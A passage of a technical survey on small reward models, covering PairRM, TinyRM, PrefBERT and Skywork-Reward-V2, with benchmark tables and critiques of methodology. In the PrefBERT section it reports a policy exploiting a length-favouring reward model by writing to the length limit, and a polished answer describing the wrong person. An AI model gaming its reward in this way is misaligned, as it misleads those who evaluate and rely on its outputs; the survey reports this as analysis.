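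Two larger decoders, both built on Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, allow a closer comparison on the original RewardBench. The joint model scored 85.7 overall and the pointwise one 83.6. The largest gap was in Reasoning, which includes the near-identical pairs of programs. There the joint model scored 94.7 and the pointwise one 86.4. The pointwise model was slightly ahead on the easier Chat section. Differences in training data may explain part of the gap.

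An earlier experiment, reported in *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation* (2021), found no benefit from pairwise reranking of short generated descriptions. Pairwise and pointwise rerankers performed about equally with up to 10 candidates, and the pointwise one was clearly better with 30.

### Turning comparisons into a choice

A joint model produces a table of comparisons, so picking the winner requires a rule. In this invented example with three candidates, the row gives the candidate placed first in the input and the column gives the one placed second. A positive number favours the row candidate.

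| Placed first | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.1 | – | 2.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.9 | – |

Jiang and colleagues tried three rules:

- **Summed logits.** A logit is a raw score before the sigmoid. For each candidate, this rule adds up the numbers in its row and subtracts those in its column. B gets (−0.1 + 2.1) − (0.3 − 1.9) = 3.6, A gets 0.8 and C gets −4.4, so B wins.
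- **Wins.** This rule counts only the sign of each comparison. A wins three of the six, B two and C one, so A is the choice.
- **One sweep.** The rule starts with one candidate, compares it with the next in both orders, keeps the better one and moves on. A beats B because 0.3 is greater than −0.1, then beats C because 0.5 is greater than 0.1.

B wins under the first rule because it beats C by so much, even though A beats B in both orders. PairRanker uses summed logits by default. *LLM-BLENDER* calls them much better than counting wins, but its own figures show little difference. On the news summaries, summed logits reached 47.39 and the other two rules 47.29. On a task of writing sentences from given words, summed logits did slightly worse than the others on one of the two metrics.

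The methods differ far more in how much compute they need. For 11 candidates, a pointwise model needs 11 passes and the full table needs 11 × 10 = 110. One sweep makes 10 comparisons, each in both orders, so it takes 20 passes. All 110 passes for the full table can run in parallel, whereas each step of a sweep has to wait for the previous winner. Jiang and colleagues found that a sweep gave better choices when they allowed only a few comparisons, and that summed logits did better when they allowed more.

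### PairRM, the released model

In November 2023 the team released PairRM, a general-purpose reward model with PairRanker's design. LLM-Blender, the project's page on Hugging Face, lists six training datasets. Four are the ones OpenAssistant used, and the other two are UltraFeedback and a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. An AI judge labelled UltraFeedback, and one of the sets shared with OpenAssistant is the synthetic one that was trivial for every encoder, although the page describes all six as human preference data. Still, PairRM learned largely from human choices, unlike the PairRanker in the 2023 paper.

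PairRM also accepts longer texts than the earlier ranker, which cut the prompt and each candidate to 128 tokens. PairRM's limit is 2,048 tokens for the prompt and both candidates together. In LLM-Blender's sample code, each candidate gets half of the tokens left after the prompt, so a 48-token prompt leaves 1,000 tokens for each. The code returns one number per comparison, and a number above zero means that PairRM ranks the first candidate higher.

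The project page reports the model's agreement with the labels in three test sets. Auto-J covers tasks such as summarising, coding and creative writing, HHH tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench set contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

| Model | Parameters | Auto-J | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 0.4 billion | 59.1% | 84.6% | 59.0% |
| UltraRM | 13 billion | 59.9% | 83.7% | 56.0% |
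| GPT-4 | not disclosed | 61.9% | 88.7% | 63.9% |
| Guessing | – | – | 50.0% | 34.3% |

PairRM roughly matches UltraRM, a decoder more than thirty times its size, and comes within five points of GPT-4 on all three. LLM-Blender credits both the joint design and the training data. It reports no pointwise model trained on the same six datasets, so how much the design and the data each contribute is unknown. The test data may also favour PairRM, because the group behind Chatbot Arena also collected the MT-Bench judgements.

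PairRM did less well on the original RewardBench, where it was the smallest model tested. It finished below the two best small models, which had 3 billion and 1.4 billion parameters and scored 70.6 and 69.5.

### Order effects

Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022) reported in *PairReranker*, the first version of the work, that after training on shuffled pairs, PairRanker picked the same response in both orders more than 90% of the time. It was also more accurate on pairs that were far apart in quality. If its inconsistent results are mostly on pairs close in quality, they affect the cases where comparing the two responses in one pass is supposed to help.

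Summing logits removes a constant bias towards the candidate that comes first. Suppose the network adds a bonus b to whichever candidate is first, and A's true advantage over C is d. The two entries are then d + b and −d + b, and subtracting the second from the first leaves 2d. In the example table, the entries 0.5 and 0.1 would give d = 0.2 and b = 0.3. Counting wins does not cancel the bonus, so here it records one win each for A and C, although A is better.

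Large language models used as pairwise judges can be much more biased by the order of the responses. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested whether models could pick the correct one of two mathematical proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in proofs, picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 85.0% to 69.7%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the reward model RRM-7B fell from 75.8 to 29.6 on an instruction-following test when the order changed. Many of these judges are decoders, whose one-way attention, unlike that of encoders, treats the two responses differently.

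Shuffling the order of the two responses in each training pair is the remedy for order bias that takes the least computation. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model's preference changes with the order. Running the model on both orders at test time also works.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Pointwise scores cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the differences r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A always add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. A joint model can represent one because it judges each pair separately. So can some other small encoders, whose fill-in-the-blank format also shows both responses.

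Choosing a single response still means breaking the cycle. Counting wins gives a three-way tie. In a sweep, the last candidate always wins because it beats whichever of the first two survives. *LLM-BLENDER* shuffles the candidates before each sweep, so the choice would be random. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns more generally that tournament-style selection can depend on the order of the matches.

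Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to represent cycles without joint reading in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. Their General Preference Model processes each response separately but gives it a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle with an angle θ, and the preference for A over B is

s(A over B) = sin(θ_A − θ_B)

With A at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°, each response is 120° ahead of the one it beats, so all three preferences equal sin 120° = 0.87. Swapping two responses changes only the sign of the preference, which rules out order effects. Comparing 11 candidates takes only 11 passes. The full model combines several such circles and weights them according to the prompt.

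Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four small datasets of cyclic preferences, with 216 to 363 examples each. It predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model reached 50.0% to 62.9%, which they compare to random guessing. But any ranking of three responses gets at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so no pointwise model could exceed 67% on complete cycles.

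Zhang and colleagues also created the cycles artificially from UltraFeedback's ratings by changing the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The results show that the model can represent cycles, but give little evidence of how often people's preferences form them when the criterion stays the same.

The model also did better on ordinary comparisons. With a 2-billion-parameter decoder, it raised the average on the original RewardBench from 74.9 to as much as 82.3, and with an 8-billion-parameter decoder from 90.6 to 91.9. A single pair of responses cannot contain a cycle, so the ability to handle cycles can't explain this gain. Perhaps it comes from the extra flexibility of using several numbers per response, which seems to help the smaller network more.

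## TinyRM: preference as a fill-in-the-blank question

TinyRM, a family of small reward models, uses the part of an encoder that already fills in masked words, whereas PairRanker trains a new scoring head from scratch. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, turned each comparison into a text whose last word is masked and trained the encoder to fill in the label of the better response. The larger models have 400 million parameters, and Pan reports that they rival a 70-billion-parameter reward model on reasoning and safety. The benchmark scores support this, but the comparison favours TinyRM in several ways.

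### ModernBERT

TinyRM is built on ModernBERT, an encoder with a base version (149 million parameters, 22 layers) and a large version (395 million parameters, 28 layers). Warner, Chaffin and colleagues designed ModernBERT by taking several improvements made to decoders since BERT and applying them to encoders (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024).

ModernBERT's most visible change is its input limit, which rises from the usual 512 tokens to 8,192. To reduce the computation for long inputs, only every third layer lets each token attend to the whole text. In the other layers, a token attends only to a window of 128 tokens around it. For an input of 8,192 tokens, this cuts the number of token pairs in each of these layers from 67 million to about one million. ModernBERT also drops padding tokens before computing anything. It marks positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares,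 which makes it easier to extend the input limit after most of the training is done.

Warner and colleagues also trained their encoder on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific writing and code, whereas most older encoders learned from ordinary text with little or no code. They masked 30% of the tokens instead of BERT's 15%.

| | ModernBERT-large | DeBERTa-v3-large |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 395 million | 434 million |
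| Language understanding (GLUE) | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| Finding answers to programming questions | 83.9 | 19.7 |
| Finding relevant documents (BEIR) | 44.0 | 25.6 |
| Tokens per second, 512-token inputs | 52,300 | 24,600 |

DeBERTa is slightly better at classifying text, but ModernBERT is twice as fast and far better with programming questions. Code in the training data explains only part of the gap on programming questions, since DeBERTa is also weak at retrieving ordinary documents.

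In pretraining, the DeBERTa-v3 encoder learned to detect words that another network had replaced, while the ModernBERT encoder learned to fill in masked words, an ability TinyRM's method depends on.

### Three training formats

Pan first tried the standard design, in which a new classification head takes a pooled hidden state as input. Pan also tried labelling every token according to whether it came from a chosen or a rejected response. This idea came from process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and Pan hoped that many labels would teach the network more than a single label per response. But when a faulty program differs from a correct one by a single token, almost all the "rejected" labels fall on correct code.

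The format that worked best is a written instruction. In Pan's example, it asks for the best choice "based on mathematical or programmatic accuracy". Two Python answers follow, labelled Choice 0 and Choice 1, and the text ends with "The better option is choice" and a masked token. The training loss is

loss = −log P(correct label | instruction, response 0, response 1)

ModernBERT's fill-in head produces a logit for each of the 50,368 entries in its vocabulary. If z₀ and z₁ are the logits for "0" and "1", and all other words are ignored, then

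P(response 0 is better) = e^(z₀) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁)) = sigmoid(z₀ − z₁)

With logits of 3.1 and 2.3, the probability is 0.69. The formula looks like the Bradley-Terry model, but as with PairRanker, z₀ depends on both responses, so TinyRM cannot score a single response on its own.

Pan's example contains no user question. Its description refers to a "problem statement", which could mean the question or only the instruction. If the inputs left out the question, the model could still detect a bug in a program, but it often couldn't judge whether a chat response answered the question.

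### Why the masked word might help

The fill-in head was trained with the encoder throughout pretraining, whereas a new classification head starts with random weights. Fine-tuning therefore only has to teach the fill-in head when to predict "0" and when to predict "1". The instruction also describes in words what the network should judge.

*It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) tested the idea on other tasks. The researchers trained ModernBERT-large on 20 million instructions with one-token answers. Without further training, it correctly answered 43.1% of the questions in MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing gives 25%. RoBERTa-large, an older encoder of similar size, scored 33.1% after the same training. They attribute the difference mainly to ModernBERT's larger and more varied pretraining data.

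The advantage nearly disappears when the task has plenty of labels. After full fine-tuning on seven classification tasks, the fill-in head averaged 84.67% and a new classification head 84.39%. This small lead may come from the 20 million instructions, which only the fill-in model had seen.

Pan says the masked-word format did much better than the other two, but gives no figures for them. TinyRM had tens of thousands of labelled pairs, and Clavié and colleagues' results suggest that with that much data the fill-in head alone would not make a large difference. Reading both responses together may matter more. Pan does not say whether the pooled head received one response or two. If it received one, the masked-word format differed from it in both head and input.

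### DoRA and frozen layers

Pan tried two ways of limiting how much fine-tuning changes the encoder. The simpler one, layer freezing, keeps the pretrained weights of the lowest layers unchanged to preserve the general information about language they encode.

The other is DoRA, short for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation (Pan's abstract calls it "directional"). It extends an earlier method, LoRA, which keeps a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

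W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about 1.05 million weights. With a rank of 128, B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, so together they have about 262,000 weights to train, a quarter as many as W₀.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by treating each column of a matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. LoRA tended to change both in proportion, whereas full fine-tuning could change one a lot and the other only a little. DoRA therefore trains the lengths, m, separately:

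W = m · (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

Dividing each column by its length gives it a length of 1, and m then rescales it. For example, the column (3, 4) has a length of 5. If training leaves m unchanged and BA turns the column into (6, 8), the direction is the same, so DoRA's result is still (3, 4). If BA turns it into (4, 3) instead, the direction changes but the length stays at 5. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained weights. Developers can compute W once after training, so DoRA does not slow down the finished model. Liu and colleagues found that DoRA beat LoRA by 1.0 to 4.4 points on commonsense questions across four Llama models.

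Pan trained separate specialist models for chat, reasoning and safety at each size, as well as one large general model, and used an automated search to choose the settings.

| Model | Frozen layers | DoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Large, chat | 26 of 28 | no |
| Large, reasoning | 12 of 28 | yes |
| Large, safety | 7 of 28 | no |
| Large, general | 5 of 28 | no |
| Base, chat | 2 of 22 | no |
| Base, reasoning | 17 of 22 | yes |
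| Base, safety | 12 of 22 | no |

Only the reasoning specialists use DoRA. The number of frozen layers follows no consistent pattern. The large chat model trains only its top two layers, while the base chat model trains all but its lowest two. The number may matter little, in which case the best setting for each model came down to chance.

Pan reports, again without figures, that DoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning on reasoning, and concludes that light training can draw out abilities the encoder already has. This fits how little training the reasoning specialists received, which was only about 213 weight updates in a single pass over 54,600 pairs, in batches of 256.

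### Results on RewardBench

The table shows percentage accuracy on the original RewardBench. Pan merged the benchmark's Chat and Chat Hard sections into one, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the three columns before it.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM large, three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
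| TinyRM base, three specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM large, one general model | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not disclosed | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

The large reasoning specialist scores 0.6 points above the 70-billion-parameter model. A score on 1,431 prompts varies by about 1.5 points either way by chance, so the two are level. TinyRM is 3.5 points behind on safety and 11 behind on chat. Pan suspects that large decoders do better on chat because their developers had already trained them on conversations. Training the encoder on conversations from an OpenAssistant dataset raised its chat score to 83.9%, which supports this.

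Pan's chat column merges two sections, Chat and Chat Hard, and seems to give the easier one, Chat, extra weight. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAssistant's model 83.2% on Chat and 22.8% on Chat Hard. Weighting these by the number of prompts gives 49%, but Pan reports 82.8%. Pan probably used later leaderboard figures, since the reasoning and safety scores also differ by a few points. But even with a perfect score on Chat, the model would need 69% on Chat Hard to reach 82.8% under this weighting. If Pan merged TinyRM's results in the same way, its score on Chat Hard may be much lower than its merged score of 78.8%.

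The reasoning score may also partly reflect writing style. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen solution is a human-written reference and the rejected one is a faulty solution from a language model. Lambert and colleagues warn that such differences in format can reveal which solution is the chosen one. The official score gives mathematics and code equal weight, so a model that got every mathematics pair right by recognising human writing would need only 82.4% on code to reach 91.2% overall.

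### Reading both responses together

Pan acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because TinyRM takes both responses as input together, while the standard RewardBench procedure scores each one separately. Some other models on the leaderboard also take both together. The most similar to TinyRM is PairRM, which is the same size and scored 49.0% on reasoning and 40.1% on safety, no better than guessing. Taking both responses together therefore doesn't by itself explain TinyRM's results.

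TinyRM differs from PairRM in its encoder, output format and training data, and the data may matter most. The reasoning specialists trained only on preference pairs from the reasoning part of the Skywork collection, and the safety specialists trained on 42,100 pairs about safety. Pan left testing the methods one at a time to future work, so the contribution of each is unknown.

Joint reading also reduces how much computation TinyRM saves. A 400-million-parameter network needs about 175 times less computation per token than a 70-billion-parameter one. But comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 inputs of two responses each, so TinyRM processes 240 responses while a pointwise model processes 16. If the responses make up most of the input, TinyRM's advantage falls from 175-fold to about 12-fold, or about 6-fold if it processes each pair in both orders. With a single sweep through the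 candidates, the advantage would still be about 90-fold. Pan does not report whether swapping the order of the responses changes TinyRM's choices.

### Three specialists against one general model

The score of 86.4 comes from three networks, and RewardBench's section labels determine which one is used for each prompt. A chatbot's users do not label their questions, so a developer would need another model to route them, and routing mistakes would lower the accuracy. For instance, a request for code that breaks into a computer could go to either the reasoning network or the safety network.

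The single general TinyRM is a fairer comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model. It scores 75.6, while the larger model scores 91.0. It is still well above OpenAssistant's 64.9, although the joint reading and the doubtful chat figure both affect that gap.

The general model was trained on all the specialists' data, about 279,000 pairs. Nearly two thirds were chat pairs, yet it scored almost 8 points below the chat specialist on chat. Its inputs also used the instruction that had worked best for each domain, which gave it some help in telling the domains apart. The three base specialists, with a total of 450 million parameters, scored almost 3 points higher overall. At this size, dividing parameters among separate networks seems to work better than putting the same total number in one shared network.

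Pan also tried to make a general model by averaging the specialists' weights, but the result did not perform well across all domains.

### Which data chose the winning runs

The search covered different learning rates, DoRA ranks, numbers of frozen layers and instruction wordings. Pan's appendices list the selected settings and the training datasets, but not a validation split or the data used to select the settings.

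If Pan used RewardBench to choose which models to publish, it served as the validation split, and luck inflates the published scores. Suppose 50 safety models all had a true accuracy of 88%. On 740 prompts, the best of them would score about 2.7 points too high if their errors were independent, and less if they failed on the same prompts. The specialists would benefit more than the general model, since Pan could choose the highest-scoring model separately for each domain.

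An error this size could not explain the gap between 91.2% and OpenAssistant's 38.5% on reasoning, but it could easily produce a 0.6-point lead over the 70-billion-parameter model. A benchmark not used in the search, such as the harder RewardBench 2, would give a cleaner measurement.

### PrefBERT: scoring against a reference answer

Pan tested TinyRM only on fixed pairs, but PrefBERT, another reward model built on ModernBERT-base, has been used to train language models. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed PrefBERT in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* to score one answer at a time against a reference answer. Its input includes both answers but not the question. A linear layer and a sigmoid convert a pooled hidden state into a score between 0 and 1.

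The 19,000 training examples have quality ratings s from 1 to 5, which Li and colleagues rescaled:

target = (s − 1) / 4

The loss is the squared difference between the score and this target. If an answer rated 4 has a target of 0.75 and PrefBERT gives it 0.60, the loss is 0.0225. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a PrefBERT score is meaningful on its own, because 0.75 corresponds to a rating of 4.

Li and colleagues used it in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, here four. Each answer's advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

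advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Rewards of 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same advantages, so even tiny differences in score can influence the policy.

The policies were small Qwen2.5 chat models, trained on about 29,500 prompts that call for long answers. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter policy under four rewards. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the reference, BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, and GRM is a 3-billion-parameter decoder reward model that does not use a reference. The middle columns show how often GPT-4 and human raters gave an answer at least 4 out of 5.

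| Reward | GPT-4 | Human raters | Average words | Answers with markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original 3B model) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 | 22% |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 | 24% |
| GRM | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 | 67% |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 | 81% |
| None (original 72B model) | 79.3% | 57.3% | 220 | 47% |

GRM gave higher rewards to longer answers, and within 60 training steps the policy was writing up to the length limit. GPT-4 rated these answers highly, but the human raters thought them worse than the original model's. Training with PrefBERT led to much shorter answers that both GPT-4 and the human raters rated well. The reference answer may have helped PrefBERT, since an answer several times longer than the reference looks less like it. Because only PrefBERT used a reference, the result does not show that a small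 encoder is generally a better reward model than a larger decoder.

The human evidence is also limited. The raters were four of the paper's authors. They did not see the models' names, but the heavy formatting could have revealed which responses came from PrefBERT's policy. The policy's overall figure of 51.0% is lower than its result on each of the three groups of prompts (60%, 55% and 55%), which is impossible for an average, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

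A well-written answer can hide a factual problem. In one published example, the policy trained with PrefBERT was asked who a certain person was and described a technology entrepreneur, while the reference described a film actor. Li and colleagues present the answer as a success in following instructions and praise its depth and narrative structure.

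## Skywork-Reward-V2: small decoders as the alternative to encoders

Most developers now build reward models, even small ones, from decoders. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, compares seven series of models that output a single score, and all seven are decoders. Pan notes that researchers have studied encoder reward models much less.

Part of the reason is historical. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) explain in *Seq vs Seq* that the field moved to decoders because they write text well, and that encoder development slowed so much that many people still use encoders from 2019. Decoders are also convenient, because a developer training a language model already has one and only needs to add a scoring head to make a reward model. The reward model then has the same tokenizer as the language model. Malik and colleagues limited their reinforcement learning tests to reward models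 with the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement.

Decoders also score higher on benchmarks. This could be due to the direction of their attention, better pretraining, or more and better preference data. Skywork-Reward-V2 provides the most evidence about the preference data.

### How Skywork selected its preference pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a set of eight decoder reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which the company Skywork AI released in 2025. They start from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, with one score per response and the Bradley-Terry loss. The new work was in the data, for which the team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

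The first stage produced about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how objective the choice was and what a good answer should contain.
2. People labelled some of the pairs with the help of these notes. They could search the web, have code run and consult chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models and kept the checkpoint that agreed best with the human labels.
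4. For each human-labelled pair, the team retrieved similar unlabelled ones, and more of them where the reward model did badly.
5. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts, and the team combined their votes.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 4 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human label:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

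The brackets mean rounding up. A pair the model gets wrong brings in eight similar pairs, a pair with p = 0.69 brings in three, and a pair with p = 0.95 brings in one.

Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, those labels cost between $10,000 and $70,000.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. The team trained a second reward model, the gold model, only on human-verified pairs. A pair passed if its original label matched the gold model's choice and that of either the first reward model or the language-model judges. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of the reversals it proposed. For one experimental 8-billion-parameter model, the team also added discarded pairs to the training data with their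 labels reversed.

### Small models beside larger ones

The table shows percentage scores on RewardBench 2, on the best-of-n part of a benchmark called RMB, and on average over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | RewardBench 2 | RMB best-of-n | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 64.3 | 70.6 | 72.3 |
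| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 68.3 | 72.1 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 78.2 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1 | 82.5 | 85.8 |
| InternLM2 reward model | 1.8 billion | 39.0 | – | 58.8 |
| Skywork's earlier Gemma 2 model | 27 billion | 75.3 | 61.5 | 71.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 | 70 billion | 76.5 | – | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | not disclosed | 64.9 | 66.1 | 70.4 |

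The 1.7-billion-parameter model beats the 70-billion one on average and on five of the seven benchmarks, losing only on the two versions of RewardBench. One of the five is a set of 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, on which it scores 67.6% and the larger model 64.2%. When Malik and colleagues ran the two 8-billion-parameter models themselves, they got nearly the same RewardBench 2 scores.

The 0.6-billion-parameter model roughly equals the earlier 27-billion one on average, but is 14 points behind on RewardBench 2. It scores higher on Math (71.6 against 67.2) but much lower on Factuality (58.2 against 76.7) and Ties (34.0 against 81.8). Factuality rises with size across the Qwen3 models, from 58.2 to 79.8, perhaps because a larger network can store more facts. The smallest model is also still very sensitive to style. When the wrong response is better presented, it picks the correct one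 only 54.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the Llama-based 8-billion-parameter model.

All eight models beat GPT-4o on RMB's best-of-n test. Liu and colleagues also had them choose among up to 32 answers on five tasks with checkable results, including mathematics and programming. The chosen answers kept improving as the number of candidates grew, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

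In reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's average score on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 38.2, while the earlier 27-billion-parameter model raised it to 34.4. The team did not report this test for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models.

### What separates these models from the encoders

The two DeBERTa encoders scored 25.3 and 32.0 on RewardBench 2, so even the smallest Skywork model is 29 points ahead of the better one. The gap is widest in Focus, where the small decoder scores 79.4 and neither encoder scores above chance. But the encoders and decoders differ in many ways besides attention direction, as a comparison of the 2026 encoder with Skywork's Llama-based 1-billion-parameter model shows.

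| | 2026 DeBERTa encoder | Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 184 million | 1 billion |
| Each token attends to | the whole input | earlier tokens |
| Pretraining task | detecting replaced words | predicting the next token |
| Instruction training before preference training | none | yes |
| Preference pairs | 60,700 | 26 million |
| Input limit in training | 512 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

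Results from decoders help to separate these causes. Using a decoder is clearly not enough for a large improvement, since the InternLM2 reward model scores only seven points higher than OpenAssistant's encoder on RewardBench 2, despite having four times as many parameters and being trained on 2.4 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues also trained a decoder separately on each of several dozen public datasets. When trained on Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming dialogues, it scored 31.3 on RewardBench 2, slightly below OpenAssistant's encoder. When trained on a version of UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train the 2026 encoder, it scored 64.7, almost 40 points above that encoder. This gap suggests that the starting model matters a great deal, although the two versions of UltraFeedback may differ and the decoder, which the team does not name, was probably much larger than the encoder. The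 poor result with Anthropic's dialogues suggests that the preference data can matter just as much.

### How much the data curation adds

Liu and colleagues used an early collection of 16 million pairs to measure the effect of each part of their pipeline. The table gives average benchmark scores at the start and after the eight rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
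|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, no curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding more uncurated data helped little, even at another 12 million pairs. However, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the 70-billion-parameter one, so the data requirement is smaller than the figure of 26 million implies.

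Human labels helped mainly when people checked the answers carefully. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Giving annotators the language models' notes raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with search and other tools raised it to 74.2. Simply paying for more human votes without these aids would therefore be a poor use of money. In a similar test, labels from language models alone added only 0.1 points.

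These experiments all used decoders. A small encoder might gain less from the same pairs if it cannot detect the factual errors the annotators found.

### The choice of starting model

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, as starting points for reward models. They trained each for one epoch on the same small NVIDIA preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, trying ten learning rates per model, and tested the results on the original RewardBench. They also trained a second version of each model to predict ratings of several qualities, such as correctness and coherence.

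Llama 3 was the default choice because, in December 2024, half of the 30 best reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard started from it. To keep the comparison fair, Ahrabian and colleagues divided the models into three size groups, with boundaries at 3 and 6 billion parameters, and compared each model with the Llama 3 model in its group. The best alternatives scored 3% to 14% higher in relative terms, so a 14% gain over a default score of 70 gives 79.8, not 84.

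Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat Llama 3 in this study. But when trained on Skywork's much larger dataset, Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, ahead of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at 82.8 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 75.4. The best starting model seems to depend on the preference data or the benchmark. A developer therefore cannot assume that the winner of either study will be the best choice for their own reward model.

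Training between pretraining and reward modelling also matters. A reward model built on the raw 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 72.9 on RewardBench. One built on a version that had first learned from example answers to instructions scored 84.2, with most of the gain in Chat Hard and Safety. When the starting model was then trained further on preferences and checkable problems, the score fell to 80.2. Encoders usually go straight from pretraining to preference pairs, so they miss the instruction training that helped most here. In Pan's experiment with TinyRM, training on conversations also raised the chat score.

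### Encoders and decoders of equal size

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023), an early study to swap a decoder reward model for an encoder, investigated whether ratings and rankings lead to different conclusions about which policy is better. Its main experiments used reward models built on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter decoder, to choose the best of 64 answers. Replacing Alpaca-7B with RoBERTa-large, an encoder about a twentieth of the size, did not remove the inconsistency between ratings and rankings. When GPT-3.5 rated the answers, the policy using a ratings-trained encoder scored 47.7% and the one using a rankings-trained encoder scored 42.0%. This check compared forms of feedback, so it does not show whether the encoder or the decoder chose better answers.

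The Ettin suite allows a much more controlled comparison. It contains an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Weller and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same architecture and trained them on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, so they differ only in attention direction and pretraining task.

The encoders did better at classification. On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2 and the 400-million-parameter decoder 88.2. Giving a decoder another 50 billion tokens of encoder-style training did not close the gap. Encoders also did better at finding relevant documents, while decoders did better on most text-generation tasks.

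A concurrent study found, in contrast, that starting with decoder training and then switching to predicting masked words nearly always worked better. But its models were trained on only 100 billion tokens. Weller and colleagues suggest that decoder training has an advantage on small amounts of text, because a decoder learns from every token and an encoder only from the masked ones.

Neither study used preference data. Scoring a response resembles MNLI in that the network reads two related texts and makes one judgement. Ahrabian and colleagues found that a decoder's score on ANLI, a similar test, was the best single predictor of how good a reward model it would become. Both points favour encoders. But the Ettin decoders were far better at answering trivia questions, and factual knowledge probably helps a reward model detect errors. Training both 400-million-parameter Ettin models on the same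 preference pairs would take little compute and would test which makes the better reward model, but no such result seems to have been published.
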